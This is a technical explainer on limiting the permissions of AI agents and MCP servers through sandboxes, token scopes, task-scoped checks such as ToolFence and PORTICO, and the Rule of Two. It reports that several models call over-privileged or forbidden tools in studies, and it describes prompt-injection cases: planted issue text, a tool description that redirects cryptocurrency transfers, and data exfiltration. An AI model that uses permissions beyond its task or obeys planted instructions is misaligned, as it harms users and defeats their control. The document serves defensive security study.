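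When the server first runs, the user has to turn each general capability in its manifest into a specific permission, for example by choosing a folder and deciding whether the server may write to it. AgentBound then starts the server, with no changes to its code, in a Docker container that contains only the approved folders and environment variables and blocks all network addresses except the approved ones. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest does not cover, AgentBound stops the server.

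The researchers tested whether a language model could write the manifests from a server's code and documentation. They generated manifests for 296 of the most popular servers, then sent 96 of them to the servers' developers for review. They reported that 80.9 per cent were correct, but about three-quarters of the developers did not reply. The published percentages correspond to 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, so the figure is based on 21 answers.

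Across 48 servers, the model's manifests matched ones written by two of the researchers on 787 of 816 decisions about whether a server needed a capability, or about 96 per cent. Many of those decisions were easy, since most servers have no use for a camera or a microphone. The two manifests were identical for 28 of the 48. Of the model's 29 errors, 23 were omissions, which would stop a legitimate function from working until somebody corrected the manifest. The other 6 would have let a server request access it did not need.

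To test enforcement, the researchers then wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH key. It succeeded when it ran normally. When they blocked its network access, it could read the key but not send it. When they also restricted its file access, it could not read the key.

In another test, of 14 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight attacks and part of a ninth. It blocked attacks that needed a forbidden file, command or address, including the one from the false Google Maps server. The five that got through stayed within the permissions or targeted only the model. In one, a server's tool description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. That second server was allowed to make transfers, so the redirected transfers broke no rule.

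These results show what a correct policy can block. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests by hand and had a tester consent to the permissions, so the experiment did not measure what an ordinary user would approve. The container installs the server's package before it restricts network access, so code that runs during installation may be able to contact addresses that the policy later forbids.

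The published timings show that the container added roughly 90 to 320 milliseconds to a server's start on macOS and 180 to 430 milliseconds on Debian Linux, excluding package downloads. After that, each operation took less than a millisecond longer on average. A client usually starts a server once per session and then waits much longer for the model's replies, so these delays are not a strong objection to confinement. A more serious objection is the work of choosing which folders and addresses a server may reach, particularly if its needs change with every task.

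Checking calls individually has a similar limit. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of controls on tool execution, found that permission checks on single calls cannot detect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination. For example, if a network rule lets the tracker server contact the tracker and a permission lets it post comments, neither prevents a comment from containing a password.

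### Where servers keep their credentials

Under the MCP specification, local servers should get credentials from environment variables, and most appear to take at least some of their configuration from there. According to manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated for 296 servers, 79.6 per cent needed to read environment variables and 83.1 per cent needed outgoing network access. The first figure is an upper estimate of how many receive secrets this way, because servers also read harmless settings from the environment. Bühler and colleagues also cite a study of 1,899 servers by Hasan and colleagues, in which about 7 per cent had security vulnerabilities, most commonly exposed credentials.

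A process can read every variable in its environment, including keys meant for other programs. One developer who reviewed an AgentBound manifest objected to its general permission to read the environment and asked for one limited to the variables the server uses. AgentBound applies that limit when it starts the container.

Copilot CLI can withhold a secret from a local server inside the sandbox. The user chooses a variable to mask and lists the hosts that may receive its real value, and the server gets a placeholder instead. When the server sends a request with the placeholder in a header, a proxy on the user's machine substitutes the real value, but only if the request is encrypted and goes to a listed host. A malicious tracker server that sent its environment to an attacker would reveal only the placeholder.

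Masking prevents the theft of a credential but not its misuse, because the proxy adds the real token whether a request reads one issue or deletes every issue. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* states that masking does not hide secrets in credential files, variables the user has not listed, or the sign-ins for remote MCP servers. Copilot CLI's default settings also let sandboxed commands read developer-tool configuration, including stored tokens for package registries.

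### Why a tool rule does not narrow a token

In GitHub's older token system, the broad `repo` scope lets an application read and change code in the user's public and private repositories and create new repositories. That system has no read-only scope for private code, so an application that needs to read one private repository has to request all of `repo`. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens let the user select particular repositories and grant read-only access.

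If the developer connects a GitHub server with a `repo` token and denies the tool that creates repositories, the client will refuse calls to that tool. But the rule applies only in the client, so GitHub will still accept the same operation if it arrives another way. The server's own code could request it, or another of the server's tools might have the same effect. If the agent's shell also has access to the token, a shell command could use it to create a repository.

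The tracker example shows how the controls differ. Suppose the developer wants to prevent deletions:

| Control | If the model misuses an honest server | If the server's code is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| The client denies the deleting tool | Blocks deletion through that tool | Does not affect requests the server makes itself |
| A sandbox limits the server to the tracker's domain | Does not block deletion | Protects other files and addresses, but does not block deletion |
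| The token does not permit deletion | The tracker refuses | The tracker refuses, unless the server has another credential |

Only the token restricts access in both columns, because the service checks it regardless of which program sent the request. The client's rule is still useful because a developer can change it immediately and can use it to require an approval prompt for an operation that the token has to permit.

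In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server disclosed information from the user's private repositories while working with a public repository that contained text from an attacker. The fault was in the token's scope rather than the server's code. The task concerned only the public repository, but the token also gave the agent access to the private ones.

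A rule for each tool would not have separated public repositories from private ones, since the agent uses the same tool to read files in both. With a token limited to the public repository, GitHub would have refused any request to a private one. The attacker might still have caused unwanted changes in the public repository, so a narrow token limits this kind of attack but doesn't prevent it.

Narrow tokens also take more work. A developer who uses ten repositories must either create several tokens or accept one that covers them all, and a token that is too narrow makes legitimate requests fail. VS Code nevertheless advises users to choose credentials with only the service permissions a task requires. A user who suspects a server must also revoke its token at the service that issued it, because resetting approvals in VS Code leaves the token valid.

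### What the MCP specification requires

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification addresses excessive scopes mainly through recommendations. Under the specification, clients should request only the scopes they need. When a client first connects to a protected server, the server should reply with the required scopes, and the client should request those. If the server doesn't specify any, the client requests all the scopes that the server publishes as supported.

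The maintainers intend that list to contain only the minimum for basic use, with the client requesting more when an operation needs it. But the server's author writes both the list and the replies. If the tracker's author lists full access as the minimum, a client that follows the specification will request full access. The user may be able to refuse on the sign-in page, but the client cannot tell on its own that reading issues requires less.

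The rules on where a token may be used are stricter. The client must name the server for which it wants a token, and each server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. This limits what a dishonest server can do with a token. If the tracker's operator tried to use the developer's token at a mail service, the mail service should refuse it, and the operator can't switch off that check because the mail service performs it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that binding a token to one server depends on support from the authorisation server that issues it.

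A server also must not pass the client's token to another service. To call one, it has to obtain a separate token from that service's authorisation server. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, forwarded tokens can bypass controls such as rate limits and make the second service's logs attribute a request to the wrong party. An attacker who compromises one service can also use the token at any others that accept it.

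The specification also recommends short-lived access tokens, so that a stolen token works for less time. None of these rules covers local servers that communicate through standard input and output. Users of these servers often create a token by hand, and may choose one with broad permissions that lasts for months.

The ban on forwarding tokens also means that two sets of permissions may apply to one request. The developer's client might hold a token that allows it only to read issues through the MCP server, while the server holds a second token that lets it read, edit and delete them at the tracker. A server working as intended enforces the narrower permission before it uses its own token. An attacker who takes over the server can skip that check and do anything the second token allows. The client never receives that token and cannot inspect its scopes, so the developer has to check them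 on the tracker's page of connected applications, if it has one.

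## How the unit of permission limits the damage

A compromised tool's reach is the set of combinations of tool, arguments and resource that can run without further consent while the existing grants last. The resource is whatever the call acts on, such as a repository, a folder or a mailbox. If a server's own code acts without a tool call, the operation it performs replaces the tool in the combination.

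*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a quantity similar to reach, called "effective authority", as every pair of operation and resource that an agent can bring about at a given time, either directly or through a credential or server available to it. Reach also accounts for the arguments and excludes anything the client would still ask about.

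If an attacker misleads the model but the server is honest, a call succeeds without a prompt only if the user's approvals cover it and the server's credentials and rights on the machine allow it. Malicious server code does not need the client's approval, so it can do anything those credentials and rights allow. Finer approvals can therefore limit what a misled model does without a prompt, but they do not restrict malicious server code.

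### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, adapted from a case in Parkinson and colleagues' paper. A developer connects a GitHub server that offers 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and gives it a token for 50 repositories. The developer asks the agent to summarise the open issues in one public repository, which takes two read-only tools. For simplicity, every tool here applies to every repository.

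If the developer approves the whole server, the agent can use 40 tools on 50 repositories without asking, which gives 2,000 tool-repository pairs. Sixteen of those tools can change something, so 800 of the pairs allow writes. If the developer approves only the two reading tools, 100 pairs remain, and none allow writes. If the approval also specifies the repository, only 2 pairs remain.

Approving individual tools removes all 800 writing pairs, and most clients support it. Limiting those tools to one repository removes access to the private repositories, but Claude Code, for example, has no allow rule that can do this for an MCP tool. The developer can get the same result by approving only the two tools and using a token that can only read the one repository. Together, these coarser controls leave 2 usable pairs, while approving the whole server with the same token leaves 24.

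The number of permitted tool-repository pairs can also grow while a grant is in effect. Suppose the server adds 5 tools and the developer gains access to 10 more repositories, which the original token also covers. An approval of the whole server now permits 45 × 60 = 2,700 pairs, and an approval of the two tools permits 120. An approval of those two tools on one repository still permits 2.

How long a grant lasts can matter more than its unit. Parkinson and colleagues measure exposure as authority multiplied by the time an agent holds it. On that measure, approving the whole server for half an hour gives 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 pair-hours, and approving two tools for 30 days gives 100 × 720 = 72,000. The comparison exaggerates the risk of the longer grant, because a misled model can use it only while the agent is running. It is also a poor guide to how quickly harm can occur, since an attacker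 can copy a file in seconds.

Surplus permissions can cause trouble even without an attacker. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models across 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases.

### The same example for each kind of compromise

Suppose one of the public issues contains planted instructions. If the developer has approved the whole server, the model can follow them to read any of the 50 repositories and publish what it finds. If the developer has approved only the two reading tools, the model can still read issues in the other 49 repositories but cannot publish anything through this server. If the approval also names the repository, the model can read only that repository's issues, which are already public.

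A tool-repository pair can still cover many different calls. If the developer adds a commenting tool for the one repository, the number of pairs rises only from 2 to 3, but the new pair lets the agent post any text. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that keep the expected tool and change a sensitive argument. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, and planted text directs the same amount to a different account, a transfer that approval of the payment tool also covers.

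Planted text from one server can also cause harm through another. Suppose the developer has connected a cloud-drive server with 10 tools and 30 folders and approved all of it, which adds 300 tool-folder pairs. Even if the developer approves the GitHub tools as narrowly as possible, planted text from either server can lead the model to use any of 302 pairs, nearly all of them on the drive. The total therefore depends mostly on the coarsest approval in the session.

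If the GitHub server's code is malicious, the approvals make no difference to what the code can do with its token.

| What the developer approves on GitHub | Misled model, GitHub only | Misled model, with the drive connected | Malicious code in the GitHub server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole server | 2,000 | 2,300 | At least 2,000 |
| Two reading tools | 100 | 400 | At least 2,000 |
| Two reading tools on one repository | 2 | 302 | At least 2,000 |
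| Two reading tools, with a token that can only read one repository | 2 | 302 | Any reading of that repository the token permits |

The figures in the last column are marked "at least" because the code can request operations that the server doesn't offer as tools. Parkinson and colleagues therefore assume that a server can use the full scope of any credential it holds. A local server may also be able to read the developer's files. None of these figures include that access, and a narrower token does not prevent it.

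### Which control limits which compromise

| Control | Model misuses an honest server | Planted text from one server leads to misuse of another | Server code is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to start a server | Removes its tools from reach | Removes both its text and its tools | Stops the code, unless it has already run during installation |
| Hiding a tool from the model | Prevents calls to that tool | Also removes the text in that tool's description | No effect on what the code does by itself |
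| Approving individual tools | Limits which tools run without a prompt | Helps only if the user also limits the other server's tools | No effect on what the code does by itself |
| Approving particular arguments | Limits recipients, files or repositories | Helps only if the limits cover the other server's tools | Limits what the client sends, not what the code does with it |
| Ending approvals sooner | Shortens the opportunity | Shortens it if the other server's approvals end too | No effect while the server runs |
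| Fixing the server's version | No effect | Blocks later changes to descriptions stored in the package | Blocks later changes, but not code that was malicious from the start |
| A narrower credential | Limits what the service accepts | Limits it if the other server's credential is narrow | Limits damage through that account |
| A sandbox around the server | Limits effects on the machine and network | Limits them if it covers the other server | Limits the files and addresses the code can use |

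A user who doesn't know which compromise to expect therefore needs controls on the server's program and credentials as well as approvals for tools and arguments.

### One destructive permission among many harmless ones

Counting pairs gives each one equal weight. Permission to read public issues in 50 repositories counts as 50, while permission to delete one repository counts as 1, though most developers would worry more about the deletion.

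Weights can correct part of this. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. If none of the 16 writing tools can administer anything, approving the whole GitHub server scores 24 × 50 × 1 + 16 × 50 × 3 = 3,600. Approving the two reading tools still scores 100, so the ratio between the two scores rises from 20 to 36.

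Under the weighted total, several small permissions can still score as high as a serious one. Permission to read nine public repositories scores the same as permission to administer one. The researchers do not present the weights as estimates of loss, and they deliberately leave confidentiality out of them, so reading a private repository scores the same as reading a public one. They handle private data through a separate rule about combinations.

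They recommend either banning irreversible actions completely or requiring new approval for every use, whatever the total. In the GitHub example, that would mean excluding deletion from the calculation and using the count only to compare what is left.

### Tools that leak data together

Counting also misses harm that arises only when an agent has several tools at once. Suppose the developer approves three read-only tools: one for issues in a single public repository, one for files in a single private repository, and one for fetching web pages. Text planted in an issue could lead the model to read a private file and request a web page with the file's contents in the address, which would send those contents to whoever runs the site.

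Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that can see private files or messages, reads text an outsider may have written, and can send information elsewhere. The data can leave through almost any channel, including a request for an image or a link that the user clicks. He criticizes MCP for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources, when each vendor can secure only its own product and nobody is responsible for the combination. A single server can also supply all three elements, as GitHub's did in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

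A user who approves tools one at a time cannot see this danger, and there are too many combinations to approve each one, since 40 tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named how to limit the combined effect of several actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps in authorising agents.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

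- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously and should require a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". An email assistant, for example, could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to the user's real inbox, or have a person check each draft to a new recipient.

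The rule is hard for coding agents to follow. An agent that fixes issue 12 reads text from a stranger, has access to the project's source code, which may be private, and changes files. Meta's example of a fast internal coding agent complies by filtering out data from untrusted authors. A company can do that when the requests come from its own engineers, but a public project that filtered out strangers' bug reports would lose much of the benefit of having an agent read bug reports.

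Both Willison and Meta restrict what an agent can do because they do not expect filters to catch every attack. Willison considers a product that stops 95 per cent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. Later evidence supports his caution. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most of the 12.

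#### Objections to the Rule of Two

Willison acknowledges that the lethal trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no private data can still do damage if planted text leads it to delete or alter something. He welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers changes of state, but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe".

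Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the property about private data also covers any sensitive system. An agent without that property may write freely, but only to systems that do not matter to the user's security, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection only if whoever applies the rule defines "sensitive" broadly enough. In their worked example of the rule, Parkinson and colleagues label the contents of private repositories as sensitive and writes to public repositories as external. Under those labels, an agent that has read strangers' issues may still change the code of the user's public repository. Planted text could therefore lead the agent to damage software that other people download, even though the agent follows the rule. On Ayzenberg's reading, the public repository should itself count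 as a sensitive system.

The rule must also account for what happened earlier in the session. Meta suggests that an agent may browse the web first and gain access to internal systems later, if it can no longer communicate externally. The order matters because what the model reads stays in its context. If the developer lets an agent read a private file, withdraws that permission and then approves a web tool, the current approvals look harmless, but the file's contents are still in the context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a session keep each property until the client discards the model's whole context, even if the permission that introduced the property has expired.

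Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not protect against excessive privileges or a user who blindly confirms a warning. The rule also offers little protection against malicious server code, which can cause harm without using planted text to mislead a model.

### The postmark-mcp package

A package from September 2025 shows what approvals can and cannot do when a server's code is malicious. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, had published the code of an MCP server on GitHub. An outside developer copied that code and released it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the company was not involved in the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident.

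According to the security company Koi, which found the problem, the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September. Koi reported that the developer deleted the package from npm after the company contacted him, but that copies already installed kept working and copying emails.

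The scale is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, but it based this on 1,500 downloads a week and its own guesses about how many users were active and how much they sent. Paubox reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. The two download figures are compatible if the package was available for little more than a week, which fits the upload date of 15 September given in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). If that date is right, the 15 clean versions covered only two days, and the package had much less time to earn users' trust than Koi's account suggests.

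Approving tools individually could have protected users who wanted only the official server's other functions, such as email templates and campaign tracking. If they had denied the sending tool, the package would have had no emails to copy. But most people presumably installed the package to send email, so they would have had to approve that tool.

For those users, a narrower approval would not have stopped the copying. The server added the extra recipient after the client had sent it the call, so neither the model nor the user could see the address. Someone who approved each email would have seen the correct recipient and text and had no reason to refuse. A rule limiting recipients to the user's own company would have allowed the same calls. Finer approvals might have reduced the number of emails the agent sent, but the attacker would still have received a copy of each one.

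Several other controls would also have failed. Nothing suggests that the tool's definition changed, so comparing definitions would probably not have triggered a new permission prompt. A sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark would probably not have helped, because a blind copy leaves through the same mail service as the original message. The Rule of Two would have permitted an agent that only sent emails written by its user, because that agent processes no untrustworthy input.

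Pinning the version would have protected anyone who had chosen 1.0.15 or earlier, but not someone who first installed the package after 17 September. Those users' best protection was to search Postmark's documentation before installing, which would have shown no official npm package. After installing, they could only rely on a mail service that restricted recipients itself, or check the service's logs for unexpected copies.

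### Servers that act before the first tool call

The postmark-mcp code stole data only when the agent sent an email, so denying the agent permission to send would have prevented the theft. A 2026 campaign did not depend on tool calls. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports the security company Apiiro's analysis of two malicious servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. The user had to copy one of them from GitHub and connect it to an agent. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the malware started before the agent's first tool call, so a permission prompt for a tool call would not have stopped it.

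In terms of the worked example, even if the developer had approved none of the server's tools, the malware would still have run with all of the developer's rights on the machine. When the user copied a cryptocurrency address, one part of the malware replaced it with one of the attackers' own. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices, though these are not confirmed losses, and Apiiro published no count of victims.

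The case suggests that approving individual tools does not contain malicious code, so the client's main chance to intervene is when the user decides whether to start the server. The attackers also manipulated the evidence users rely on for that decision. One of their repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches a developer might plausibly run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to come from a batch of fake accounts.

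Sometimes even refusing to start the server is too late. In June 2026, the vulnerability database OSV recorded a package that imitated GitHub's MCP server and, according to *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), sent information about the user's machine to an outsider during installation. If a developer installed the package before connecting it to a client, the package would have sent this information before the client could ask for permission to start the server.

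Checking the publisher would have exposed the imitations of Postmark and GitHub, but it does not help when an attacker takes over a genuine package. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes such a case from September. The attacker compromised two packages of MemOS, a system that gives agents long-term memory, and used them to steal developers' secrets. One was an agent plugin, and a user who had confirmed that it came from the right publisher would still have installed the malicious version.

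## Permissions narrowed to the task

Approvals can limit what a misled model does with an honest server, but a fixed set of permissions is too broad for most tasks because it has to cover everything the user might ask for. Suppose the developer asks the agent to summarise issues on Monday, fix a failing build on Tuesday and post a comment on Wednesday. If task *i* needs the set of permissions *Pᵢ*, a fixed grant that never interrupts the developer must contain *P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃*. The agent can therefore change code and post comments on Monday, when it only needs to read.

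Each new kind of task enlarges the union without changing what any single task needs. Such excess permissions are common even in systems without agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study which found that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed.

### Limits that come from the request

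A task-scoped permission is limited by the user's current task and ends with it. It can apply at five levels. The table shows what each level could mean if the developer asks the agent to read issue 12 and post a comment saying that a fix is under review.

| Level | What it controls | Possible limit for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the model can see | Only the reading and commenting tools |
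| Call | Whether a call may run now, and how often | One comment, after the agent has read the issue |
| Argument | Which values a call may contain | The issue number must be 12 |
| Returned data | What a tool's result may influence | The issue's text may inform the comment but cannot authorise another action |
| Delegation | What a second agent receives | An agent that checks the wording gets no access to the tracker |

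Clients' existing rules already apply at the first two levels and sometimes the third, but a user writes them before knowing the task. Delegation needs its own limit because a second agent may have separate credentials and memory. Surapani and colleagues argue that in a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as one agent passes it to another.

### Do models restrain themselves?

Task-scoped limits matter partly because some models with broad permissions use more than a task requires. In the 544-scenario test from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), six of 11 models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have extra power, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a validation step. The first call to each ordinary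 tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions. The researchers count a choice as over-privileged if the agent calls a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

The rate of over-privileged choices ranged from 2.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors prompted many of these choices. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. In one model, it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, while the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

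In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in October and found that this measure can understate the problem. It doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice by the original definition in 18.0 per cent of scenarios, but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one at some point in only 7.9 per cent, but it completed just 19.9 per cent of the tasks because it usually reported the errors and stopped.

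Every scenario offers an unnecessary powerful tool and makes the ordinary tools fail, so these rates do not estimate how often agents overreach in normal use. Without those failures, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6 and 8 per cent of scenarios. The rates also vary with the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9 per cent in the original study and 12.9 per cent in the rerun.

An operator might instead write the limits into the model's instructions, but in one test this reduced forbidden tool calls without eliminating them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models on 200 tasks for which the most relevant tool was forbidden to the agent. With no rules, the models called a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 per cent of tasks. When the instructions listed every permitted tool and forbade the rest, the rate fell to 4.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5 per cent for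 Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Uppala also built a proxy that removes forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it and checks each call again. The rate was then zero, as the design guarantees. In a test on one machine, the proxy typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to produce a tool list.

The main test probably raised the rates under written rules because it required the model to call a tool every time. Uppala ran a second test without this requirement, using 100 different requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. Under written rules alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Hiding the forbidden tools raised Qwen's figure to 86 per cent. However, on 140 permitted requests, Qwen succeeded less often with the proxy (48.6 per cent) than with written rules (60.7 per cent), while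 Llama succeeded slightly more often with the proxy.

The models in these studies are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave better. Uppala's proxy would block forbidden tools whatever the model did, but it bases its limits on the agent's role, not the task. An agent with the payments role can see payment tools even when the user hasn't asked for a payment.

### How ToolFence checks each argument

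ToolFence, the system built by Li and colleagues, derives narrower limits from the request itself. For the comment on issue 12, it would work as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside data, a separate language model translates the user's request into permissions. This model sees only the request and a reviewed list of tools, their arguments and their effects. It does not see the descriptions that servers supply, so a malicious description cannot influence the limits.
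2. Each permission names a tool, its effect, a stage of the task, a maximum number of uses and a rule for each argument. A fixed argument must equal a value in the request or in a trusted record. A derived argument must match a value that a named tool has returned during this session. The agent may choose a free argument for itself. Here, the issue number is fixed at 12 and the permission allows one comment.
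3. The agent starts work and proposes a call. A conventional program, with no language model, checks the tool and its effect, the stage, the arguments and the remaining uses. The call runs only if every check passes.
4. The program reserves one use before it sends the call, so the agent cannot post a second comment under the same permission.
5. If a call breaks a rule, ToolFence refuses it. If the original permissions simply omitted a step, another isolated model reviews whether the request requires that step and may add a permission. The agent must then propose the call again, and the program checks it again.
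6. The tool's result returns to the agent as data. It can supply the value of a derived argument, but it cannot create a permission.

If planted text in issue 12 told the agent to comment on issue 13 instead, the program would refuse the call. In the researchers' bill example, the recipient must come from the bill the user named, so an account number from any other source fails the check. A comment's text is harder to control because the first model may treat it as a free argument, which the program does not restrict.

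Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four benchmarks. The table gives their results for Qwen3-max, as percentages without and with ToolFence.

| Benchmark | Main form of attack | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Planted text in data the agent reads | 21.2 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 64.3 | 55.2 → 62.1 |
| ASB | Planted text and false memories | 40.2 → 4.2 | 71.5 → 67.2 | 46.3 → 48.4 |
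| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3 → 29.4 | 62.4 → 61.1 | 35.1 → 50.3 |
| MCPTox | Malicious tool descriptions | 38.1 → 6.1 | 67.2 → 65.4 | 43.4 → 56.2 |

No AgentDojo attack succeeded with any of the four models. The other models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma 3 27B, though Gemma could not complete AgentLAB because the tasks exceeded its context window. On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence increased the average time per case by a factor of 1.63, from 6.31 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, an earlier system that runs each task through its own interpreter and tracks the source of every value, also stopped every AgentDojo attack. But it took 81.7 seconds per case and completed only 43.1 per cent of the tasks without an attack.

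The best evidence for checking arguments comes from tests of ToolFence with one part removed at a time. With Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, attacks succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time against the full system and 24.0 per cent without the argument checks. Task completion under attack barely changed, at 44.3 and 45.0 per cent respectively. When a language model judged every call instead, 7.0 per cent of attacks succeeded and the process took twice as long as with the full system.

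In another experiment, the researchers compared increasingly narrow permissions on 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones. Permissions that named only the tool let through 89 per cent of the unauthorised calls. Adding checks on the stage, the number of uses and the source of the arguments cut this to under 2 per cent, and no version refused a legitimate call. The size of each improvement is weak evidence of how well the checks would work against real attacks, because the researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test specifically to exercise the stage and use checks. Those two checks stopped 226 of the 285 calls.

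A score of zero on AgentDojo means only that the attacks in that test failed. Li and colleagues used six general-purpose attack strategies there, and AgentLAB's attacks were also fixed in advance, so neither benchmark shows how ToolFence would fare against an attacker who had studied it. The adapted attacks that Willison described succeeded, which is a reason for caution. Before ToolFence can use each tool, somebody must also review it and decide which of its arguments are sensitive, and the benchmarks don't measure that work.

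### Ending a permission when its purpose ends

An agent may need a permission for only part of a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws a coding agent's temporary permissions once their purpose has ended. In the paper's example, an agent adds a timeout option to one source file and then needs to carry the change into a second file.

A written contract for the task lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later and what it may never use. The second file is one the agent may request later. When it does, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a temporary handle, which works only for that file, that kind of action and that grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle, removes it from the options shown to the model and rejects any attempt to reuse it.

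PORTICO ends or renews a grant only in response to a trusted event, such as the result of a test it launched, a change of phase in the surrounding workflow, or a person's authenticated decision. The grant does not change if the model merely writes that it has finished or needs a file again.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to use an expired permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. The results were the same in six more cases, which covered file writes, changes to git and network requests. These tests confirm that withdrawal works, but they do not measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission.

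In the main evaluation, Santos-Grueiro ran Qwen3-Coder 30B five times in each of 17 security scenarios. The agent took a forbidden action in every run with full access, in 82 per cent of runs with a fixed allowlist, and in none with PORTICO. But on 37 coding tasks, also run five times each, it finished 87 per cent of runs under PORTICO, compared with 97 per cent under the allowlist. It finished only 21 per cent when it could not request anything beyond its initial permissions.

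The zero rate needs careful reading because the same contract determines both what PORTICO blocks and what the scorer counts as forbidden. If the contract permits a file the task doesn't need, the agent can open it without changing the score. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. PORTICO also cannot erase what the model has already read from a file.

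### Charging an agent for the authority it holds

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent's permissions grow and shrink without a separate contract for each task. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner, but never a combination the organisation forbids, such as all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

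Each additional permission is a lease with a maximum length. In the researchers' example this is 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight, so the agent can hold a reading permission for 60 minutes and a writing permission, with a weight of 3, for 20. The agent also pays for every minute it holds one. The cost per minute is

*ρ = s × Σ(h × w)*

where *w* is the weight of each permission and *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* equals 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. With one of the Rule of Two's three properties present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third outright.

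Suppose an agent that has read public issues must fix a failing build in a public repository. It already has one property, untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the repository adds a second property, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 if the agent requests them separately, because the second request raises *h*. If the agent reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for another six, it uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. If it requested both at the start and held them for 20 minutes, it would use 20 × 12 = 240.

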